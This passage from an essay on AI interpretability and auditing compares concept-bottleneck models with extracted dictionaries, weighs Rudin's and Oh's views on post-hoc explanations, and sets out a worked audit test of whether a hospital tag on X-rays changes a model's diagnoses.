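The same thing could happen with X-rays. If every pneumonia image in the training data has the label "cloudy lung", a bottleneck model could learn to raise its "cloudy lung" score whenever it detects the hospital tag. The doctor and the regulator would then see a medically plausible reason for the prediction. In this respect the bottleneck is worse than an extracted dictionary, because it can't display a cue that its designers didn't think of, whereas the dictionary might have contained an atom for the tag.

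This doesn't refute Rudin's position in general. For a loan decision based on ten numbers, a short scoring table may predict as well as a neural network, and anyone can check it by hand. An image has no such short list of inputs, so even a model designed to be readable has to use a network to recognise its concepts, and someone has to test whether the concepts' names fit what the network detects. Such a model leaves the company somewhat less free to choose its explanation, but it needs much the same tests as a dictionary.

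Oh defends the opposite position, that post-hoc explanations can justify beliefs if researchers treat them as approximations and test them rigorously. Oh draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a reliable process can justify a belief even when nobody can fully explain how the process works. Oh also cites scientific practice, where deliberately simplified models often lead to real understanding.

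However, Oh's defence is limited to scientific research with open models and explicitly excludes proprietary systems. Oh also distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts, and mainly defends using explanations to understand the phenomenon. A biologist who gets an idea from a dictionary can test it in the laboratory, and if the idea holds up, it hardly matters whether the dictionary described the network correctly. A regulator wants to know about the network itself, so the dictionary's description of it has to be correct.

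The requirements to test a claim and state its limits also apply to audits, and they seem a better basis for accepting evidence than whether an explanation came before or after training. Suppose an auditor finds an atom for the tag, digitally removes the tag from 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays that have it, and sees no diagnosis change. The auditor can then report with 95 percent confidence that removing the tag would change fewer than 0.3 percent of diagnoses for X-rays from the same source. The dictionary led the auditor to test the tag, but the evidence for the claim is the edited images, which the company or a court's own expert can check. The claim covers only one cue, one version of the model and one source of X-rays.
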